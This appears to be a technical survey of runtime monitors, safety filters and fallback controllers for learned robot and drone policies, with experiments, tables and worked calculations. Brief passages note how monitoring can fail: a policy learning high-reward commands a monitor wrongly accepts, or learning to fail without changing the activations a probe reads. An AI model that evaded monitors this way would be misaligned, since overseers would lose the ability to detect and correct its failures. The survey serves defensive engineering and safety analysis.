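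The team tested this on a pendulum with two learning algorithms. When they replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's and trained on the replacement, the finished policy issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. When they penalised the original command and ended the training run safely, the policy completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. One of the two algorithms was off-policy, so this result conflicts with SAC's success in Hamilton's study. Corrected commands seem to be unreliable training data, but not useless. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) even prefers them for retraining because they require no simulation. In that paper, though, the policy has already learned from its own commands, and those samples stay in the data at first.

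In the main test, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates of the policy. Phan and colleagues tested the policy by itself from 1,000 starting points before and after this retraining. The number of runs that would have triggered the monitor fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The updates improved the policy more than 3 million extra samples of ordinary training did, presumably because they concentrated on situations the policy handled badly. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the policy may have partly learned that particular course.

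In a second simulation, the team controlled an artificial pancreas with a policy they had deliberately undertrained. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Every update produces an untested network, so Neural Simplex depends on the monitor staying on. A real robot would also need computing power for the simulation and the updates.

### Robots that play against people

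In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to cross the other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The team first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game policy with the filter on, without penalizing the policy when the filter intervened. The filter stays on at deployment.

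In simulated tournaments, these policies won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives. The strongest opponent in the pool beat them by only 11 percentage points, while each alternative had an opponent that beat it by at least 54. Adding the filter to the alternatives after training made them safer but hardly better at winning.

The team also proved a two-player version of Oh and colleagues' theorem, but it requires perfect filters and opponents who play safely. The learned filter did not meet the first requirement, since the robots still broke a safety rule in 10% of games with it on.

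The team then tested a real robot against a person, with ten trials for each policy and role. The policy and filter ran 50 times a second on a Jetson Nano, and external trackers supplied both players' positions. As attacker, the robot with the filter-trained policy scored in seven trials and stayed safe in eight. With the best alternative, it scored in five and stayed safe in six. That difference is too small to mean much after ten trials. The alternatives also ran without a filter, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training with a filter from the effect of using one during the test.

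### A policy that chooses when to act

In *Learning When to Act*, the policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computation and communication. If the monitor predicts too much tilt by the end of an interval, a linear fallback controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. The policy loses 100 points for each override during training, and the monitor stays on at deployment.

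The table compares average intervals in simulation. The classical rule uses a mathematical model to pick the longest interval that meets a stability condition.

| Machine | Classical rule | Policy without monitor | Policy with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.20 s | 0.27 s | 0.39 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.21 s | 0.17 s | 0.31 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 0.08 s | 0.22 s | 0.28 s |

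The monitor let the policies use longer intervals, perhaps because they could try risky ones in training without losing control. The longer intervals made control less precise. Over 50 seconds, the pendulum's typical tilt was about 5 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees under the classical rule.

For a quadrotor in three dimensions, the policy averaged 0.30 seconds between commands and never triggered the monitor. The fallback's proof does not hold for this quadrotor, and according to the linear model, the fallback could make some errors grow by 19% with each update. The lack of overrides therefore showed that the policy performed well in those tests, but not that the fallback would have worked if needed.

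### Leaving the filter behind

Chiu and colleagues used their filter only to set the reward in training, never to correct a command. They penalized the policy when its thrusts differed from the filter's, when the drone came close to a safety boundary, and when the filter could find no safe command. They introduced these penalties late in training because a collision filter doesn't help a policy that can't fly yet.

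In simulation, eight drones either crossed an obstacle field side by side or swapped places within it. Chiu and colleagues also compared critics with and without a memory. The critic is a second network that judges the policy's actions during training. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which all eight drones arrived without a collision.

| Critic | Task | With filter penalties | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
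| With memory | Straight crossing | 88% | 33% |
| With memory | Swapping places | 48% | 14% |
| Without memory | Straight crossing | 76% | 76% |
| Without memory | Swapping places | 34% | 30% |

Chiu and colleagues emphasise the drop from 48% to 14%, but the penalties made almost no difference with the simpler critic. If each variant was trained only once, part of the drop could be chance.

The full version did slightly better than two conventional planners that need much more computing power, and it worked on six real drones. Still, more than half of the simulated swaps ended with a collision or a drone that did not arrive, and there was no filter to prevent the collisions.

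### Does a well-trained policy still need its monitor?

*CBF-RL* (2025) makes the strongest claim for removing the filter after training. It trains policies with a filter and a matching reward, and argues that they learn the safety limits well enough to run without the filter. A Unitree G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs this way. Such demonstrations show that a policy can work without a filter, but they don't establish how often it would fail.

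Removing the filter frees computing time and avoids needless corrections. It also lets engineers train with a filter that the robot could not run. In Chiu and colleagues' simulations, for example, the filter had obstacle information that the drones' own sensors could not provide.

A policy that rarely needs its monitor in training conditions may need it more often when those conditions change. In *Learning When to Act*, a policy that balanced a pole on a cart needed the monitor in only 0.04% of steps. When the team made the machine 30% lighter, the monitor intervened in 13.9% of steps, and every run still ended safely.

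Good training makes dangerous situations rarer, and a monitor with a fallback can resolve some of those that remain, so their benefits multiply. In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, retraining cut dangerous situations from 100 to 8 in 1,000 runs. If a monitor and its fallback failed to resolve one in ten of these situations, the original policy with the monitor would fail in 10 of 1,000 runs. The retrained policy would fail in up to 8 without the monitor and in fewer than one with it.

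This calculation assumes that training does not make the monitor less effective, but reinforcement learning can find high-reward commands that the monitor wrongly accepts. Engineers should therefore retest the monitor with the policy that trained alongside it. If they later tighten the monitor's limits, they may also have to retrain the policy.

A drone too small for a full filter could still keep a simple check or two, such as SOTER's battery rule.

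## What is lost when the monitor is much weaker than the policy?

SOTER's battery rule takes one subtraction and one comparison, so it would run on almost any chip and could protect a drone from a policy of any size. But it wouldn't stop the drone from flying to the wrong house. A weak monitor's guarantees still hold, but they tend to cover fewer of the things that can go wrong. A slow monitor also has to intervene earlier than a fast one.

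### Why the guarantee survives

A monitor that allows for every possible command can treat the policy as a black box, as SOTER does. If engineers replaced a policy the size of RAPTOR's (2,084 parameters) on Crenshaw's car with one the size of ScaleVLA's (552 billion), the check would take the same few multiplications and the proof would not change.

The guarantee still requires the policy's commands to stay within the assumed range and the model of the machine to be accurate. A more capable policy could fly faster and closer to the machine's limits, where models are least reliable.

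Engineers can also combine small monitors. Desai and colleagues call a policy, its fallback and its monitor a module. They prove that if every module meets SOTER's conditions and no two modules control the same outputs, all the modules' safety guarantees hold together. Engineers can then use two simple checks, one for the battery and one for the distance to obstacles, instead of a complicated check that covers both. The condition on outputs prevents conflicts in which one fallback commands a landing while another commands a climb.

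A larger policy usually handles a wider range of tasks, though, and many of its possible mistakes have nothing to do with speed or distance. The same guarantee therefore covers a smaller share of its failures.

### What a slow check costs

SOTER's monitor looks two periods ahead, so a slower processor makes it switch to the fallback earlier. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at v = 10 metres per second and can accelerate at a = 5 and brake at b = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2b = 10 metres to stop. The monitor leaves the policy in control only if the distance to the wall is at least

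2Δv + ½a(2Δ)² + (v + 2Δa)²/2b

With Δ = 0.1 seconds, this distance is 2 + 0.1 + 12.1 = 14.2 metres. The last column of the table shows the highest speed at which the policy could stay in control with 20 metres of clear space ahead.

| Monitor period Δ | Distance covered before braking | Speed by then | Braking distance | Switching distance | Highest speed with 20 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
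| 0.01 s | 0.2 m | 10.1 m/s | 10.2 m | 10.4 m | 13.9 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 2.1 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 14.2 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 12.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 35 m | 5.8 m/s |

The drone is equally safe in every row, but with the slowest monitor it has to fly at less than half the speed in the same space. The gains from a faster processor soon become small. Cutting Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds saves 3.8 metres, while an infinitely fast monitor would save only another 0.4. A microcontroller can easily run a check of a few dozen operations every 10 milliseconds, so a weak chip limits this drone very little as long as the check is simple.

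A more sophisticated check can be worse if it is slow. Suppose a monitor could prove that the policy would never accelerate towards the wall, but the analysis raised Δ to 0.1 seconds. Its switching distance would be 2 + 10 = 12 metres, compared with 10.4 metres for the crude check, which runs every 0.01 seconds and assumes the worst case. The sophisticated monitor would have to run about every 0.02 seconds to match the crude check.

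These figures assume exact measurements. If the drone's position estimate could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor would have to add 2 metres to every switching distance, so a better sensor might help more than a faster processor.

### What a monitor can enforce with little memory

Some limits on monitors would remain even with unlimited computing power. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that if a monitor can only watch a program step by step and stop it, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that forbid some bad event. Any violation of such a rule shows up after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

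A monitor that stops a drone for breaking a rule can enforce "Never fly above 120 metres". It cannot enforce "Return home eventually", because a drone that has not returned yet might still do so, and the monitor therefore never has grounds to stop it. It also cannot enforce rules that compare several flights. For example, a single flight cannot show whether a delivery drone's routes reveal what its customers ordered.

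Schneider also points out that a monitor cannot stop time. Stopping a program can prevent it from sending a file, but it does not help a drone that must land within 60 seconds of a low-battery warning. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) sorts actions by whether the monitor can insert them, block them, do both or only observe them. A drone's monitor can insert or block a motor command, but it can only observe a gust of wind or a draining battery. To enforce the landing deadline, the monitor needs a fallback that can land the drone.

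In theory, a monitor can enforce more kinds of rule if it can hold back actions until it has verified that they are harmless. Khoury and Hallé note that this is often unrealistic, because some actions must reach the outside world before their consequences can be seen. Delaying motor commands is especially impractical, since a command that arrives a second late is usually useless. Holding actions back also takes memory. In *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement*, the user limits that memory, and the monitor must select what to discard when the memory is full.

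Even a monitor that never holds actions for later release must store enough information about the past to apply its rules. With k bits of memory, it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of history. Suppose a farm drone may spray 20 fields in any order but must not spray any field twice. The monitor has to distinguish all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sets of sprayed fields, so it needs 20 bits.

With only 10 bits, the monitor has 1,024 states, so some histories that call for different decisions must share a state. The monitor must either let some violations through or block some permitted actions. An engineer could group the fields in pairs and have the monitor block both fields once the drone has sprayed either. The drone would never spray a field twice, but it could spray only 10 of the 20.

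The kind of information a monitor stores can matter more than the amount. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that record which events have happened but not their order. Suppose a drone must inspect a north tower and a south tower in either order, then land on the pad beside each, starting with the tower it inspected last. After both inspections, such a monitor has the same record whichever tower came first, so it cannot determine which pad the drone may land on first.

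Fong proves that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a rule with this structure. For the drone, the monitor would store four yes-or-no entries, one for each inspection and landing. Yet three bits would be enough if the engineer used them to number the eight stages the rule distinguishes. Fong also shows that order often doesn't matter. For example, this kind of monitor can enforce a rule that denies a program access to the user's files once it has opened a network connection.

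Schneider did not expect limited memory to be a problem in practice, because real security rules need only modest storage. This seems right for rules about a drone's events too, since even a Crazyflie's 192 KB of memory holds more than 1.5 million bits. But memory can be a problem for rules about camera images, because a single greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 307 KB at one byte per pixel, more than the Crazyflie has.

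### A simple filter on a policy that plans ahead

A simple check often looks only a moment ahead, while a policy may have learned manoeuvres that take much longer. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a check of this kind with a learned policy in simulated city airspace with about 65 delivery drones per run. Each drone follows a fixed route and can change only its speed. Once a second, the policy chooses to slow down by about 2.6 metres per second, speed up by the same amount or hold its speed. Two drones that pass within 100 metres of each other count as a near mid-air collision.

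The policy had learned to avoid these almost completely when satellite navigation was accurate. Zongo and Wei then corrupted the positions and speeds the policy received, as an attacker might, so that other drones seemed further away and less threatening than they were. At full strength (R = 1), the errors reached 60 metres along each horizontal axis and 2 metres per second in speed.

They compared two remedies, both of which begin by estimating the worst case. The software takes the reported positions and moves each pair of drones towards each other by the largest error it allows for. It then uses the result in one of two ways:

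- **Action filter.** The software tests each of the three possible commands with a barrier function that combines separation and closing speed. A command passes if the function falls by no more than 20% in the next second. The drone carries out the passing command closest to the policy's choice.
- **Observation filter.** The software gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds instead of the reported ones. The drone carries out whatever the policy then commands.

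Neither filter needs much computation. The action filter evaluates its barrier function three times, and the observation filter runs the policy once more.

The action filter made no measurable difference to safety, whatever size of error it allowed for. When it allowed for the full 60 metres, it overrode nearly every command while navigation was good. The observation filter worked much better. The table gives near collisions per run over 100 runs at each level, with the filter allowing for 70% of the maximum error. The averages include levels that the table leaves out.

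| Strength of the corruption, R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate navigation) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose, from 250 to 375 metres. But with accurate navigation, near collisions increased from two to eight in 100 runs, which could be due to chance. Zongo and Wei attribute the increase to excessive caution, and the rate with accurate navigation also rose when the filter allowed for the full error. A drone that slows down for a nonexistent conflict may get in the way of the one behind it.

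The size of the allowance matters a great deal. When the filter allowed for only 10% of the maximum error, near collisions stayed common from R = 0.25 upwards. Engineers would not know the true R during a flight, so they would have to estimate it from the surroundings. Zongo and Wei suggest allowing for 70 to 100% of the maximum error in streets between tall buildings and 40 to 50% in suburbs. They did not measure how the extra caution affects flight time.

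They attribute the difference between the filters to how far ahead each one looks. The barrier condition covers one second, while the policy had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over many seconds. Overriding one command can disrupt the whole sequence. The observation filter instead gives the policy more pessimistic observations and lets it plan its own sequence from them.

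This is plausible, but some of the action filter's failure may come from its tuning. Increasing the weight on closing speed made the filter less safe, until it did worse than no filter. At the smallest weight tested, it seems to have helped somewhat.

Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the result is also not evidence against action filters in general. They designed this barrier function by hand and added it to a finished policy that had only three commands. They cite other work in which teams trained the barrier function and the policy together and got better results.

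Zongo and Wei point out that only the action filter provides a guarantee independent of the policy, which may matter for certification. But that guarantee is worth little unless its assumptions hold, including that the other drone keeps its speed and course for the next second. Near collisions were about as common with the filter as without it, even though it nearly always found a command that passed, so the simulation evidently did not always meet those assumptions.

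### Monitors that depend on the policy

The observation filter relies on the policy to respond sensibly. If the policy speeds up when another drone seems to be 60 metres away, nothing else prevents a collision. The filter also relies on accurate headings, which Zongo and Wei assumed it would always have. They warn that an attacker who could alter the headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

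Detectors that read a policy's activations, such as the Progress Probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues, also depend on the policy. Schneider gives two conditions for protecting a monitor from the program it watches. The program must not be able to change the monitor's internal state, and the monitor's input must reflect correctly and completely what the program does. Running a probe on a separate chip can meet the first condition but cannot ensure the second, because the probe's input still comes from the policy's computer.

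Improving a detector helps less when the policy and the monitor fail for the same reasons. Suppose half of a robot's failures come from a problem that also makes the monitor miss them, such as a smeared camera lens. If the monitor catches 90% of the other failures, it catches 45% overall. Improving the 90% to 99% raises the total only to 49.5%. Adding a second sensor that lets the monitor catch half of the lens failures would raise the total from 45% to 70%.

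A dependent monitor also needs more maintenance. Retraining the policy may change its activations, so engineers would have to refit the probe and set a new threshold. If they penalised alarms during training, the policy might learn to fail without changing the activations the probe reads.

A monitor that reads the policy's activations can still help detect that a task is going wrong, but the robot would then need a separate check to prevent collisions, with its own sensors where possible.

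### False alarms when failures are rare

A detector's test results can look much better than its performance in daily use, because tests usually include many more failures. If a share p of runs fail, the detector catches a share D of them, and it raises a false alarm in a share F of good runs, the share of alarms that are real is

Dp / (Dp + F(1 − p))

In simulation, the Progress Probe caught 64% of failures at a 5% false alarm rate. Half of the test runs failed, so about 93% of its alarms were real. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 runs if the two rates stayed the same while failures became rarer.

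| Runs that fail | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 320 | 180 | 25 | 93% |
| 20% | 128 | 72 | 40 | 76% |
| 1% | 6.4 | 3.6 | 49.5 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 1.3% |

As the policy improves, a larger share of the same monitor's alarms will be false. If the policy fails in one run in five, an operator who responds to an alarm will usually find a real problem. If it fails in one run in 100, about eight alarms in nine will be false.

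A larger detector barely changes this. The fine-tuned four-billion-parameter Robometer caught 72% of failures at the same false alarm rate, which would raise the share of alarms that are real from 11% to 13% when 1% of runs fail. Even if a detector caught every failure, that share would be 17%. To make half of the alarms real at a 64% detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.65%.

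Conformal calibration would need at least 154 successful runs to guarantee a limit that low. The higher threshold would also catch fewer failures, so the false alarm rate would have to be lower still.

If 1% of runs fail, the probe raises nearly eight false alarms for every failure it catches. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it raises about 78. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. The monitor may be well worth having if an alarm only pauses the robot for a few seconds and catching a failure prevents a broken dish, but probably not if each alarm calls a technician.

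Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm would help only if they make different mistakes. If two detectors had the probe's rates and independent errors, both would raise a false alarm in only 0.25% of good runs. When 1% of runs fail, 62% of their joint alarms would be real, but they would catch only 41% of failures. Two probes that read the same activations would probably raise many of their false alarms in the same runs, which would remove much of the benefit. Pairing a probe with a timeout or a force sensor in the gripper could work better than pairing it with a second probe.

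### Giving the checker more computing power

Some mistakes are hard to recognise without understanding the instruction and the scene. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put a plastic container in a drawer. It grasps the container correctly but puts it in the oven, where the plastic could melt or catch fire. A monitor that checks only speed and distance might accept every movement.

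Their remedy is a verifier, a network that scores how well a proposed action fits the camera image and the instruction. It has a billion parameters, and the robot averages the output of three copies with different random seeds. The system works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts moving, a vision-language model looks at the scene and rewrites the instruction in eight ways.
2. At each decision, the policy proposes five action chunks for each wording, or 40 in total.
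3. The verifier scores every chunk against the original instruction.
4. The robot selects the wording with the best average score, then carries out the best chunk for that wording.

The verifier learns only from recordings of successful runs, so nobody has to collect or label failures. In each training step, it receives a large batch of actions, images and instructions, and learns to score matching combinations higher than mismatched ones.

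Kwok and colleagues tested this in simulation with instructions worded to confuse the policy. On four familiar tasks, the policy π0 succeeded in 41.5% of runs. Extra training on reworded instructions raised this only to 44%, but adding the verifier to the retrained policy raised it to 65.5%. On three tasks in unfamiliar scenes, the original policy succeeded in 29.7% of runs, and the retrained policy with the verifier succeeded in 62%. An earlier verifier with seven billion parameters performed poorly on the difficult instructions, so a verifier's training can matter more than its size.

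The paper reports two sets of figures for its main comparison. In one, the verifier beats extra policy training by 22 percentage points on familiar tasks and 13 on unfamiliar ones. In the other, it does so by 15 and 12. The larger figures seem to compare a policy with both the extra training and the verifier to one with only the extra training. The smaller figures are a fairer test of the title's claim, and they still support it.

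Kwok and colleagues also enlarged the verifier from 250 million to a billion parameters, gave it more reworded instructions and averaged up to eight copies. Each change made it better at picking the right action for a recorded scene. On two tasks with a real robot arm, success rose by 30 and 60 percentage points.

This shows that extra computing power can make a checker better at judging tasks. But a verifier of this kind only ranks the proposed actions, and the robot always carries out the top-ranked one, even if all 40 are bad, so it is not a safety monitor. In a harder set of simulated tasks with the policy π0.5, the verifier raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.1%, so the robot still failed in most runs. Kwok and colleagues mention runtime monitoring as a possible extension. That would at least require a threshold below which the robot refuses to act, and it would have the same problem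 with false alarms as any other detector.

The system is also slow. On a desktop graphics card, generating 16 proposals takes 445 milliseconds, compared with 56 for a single one. Scoring them adds only 8 milliseconds, because the part of the verifier that processes the image and instruction runs in parallel with the policy. At the same rate, generating the 40 proposals used in the tests would take about 1.1 seconds. That may be acceptable for an arm moving a container, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 11 metres between decisions.

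Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of a monitor's computing power. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare a 2,000-parameter probe with a four-billion-parameter model, but the two also differ in their inputs and training data. Kwok and colleagues vary the size of one design, but they measure how well it ranks recorded actions, not how many of a policy's failures it would catch.
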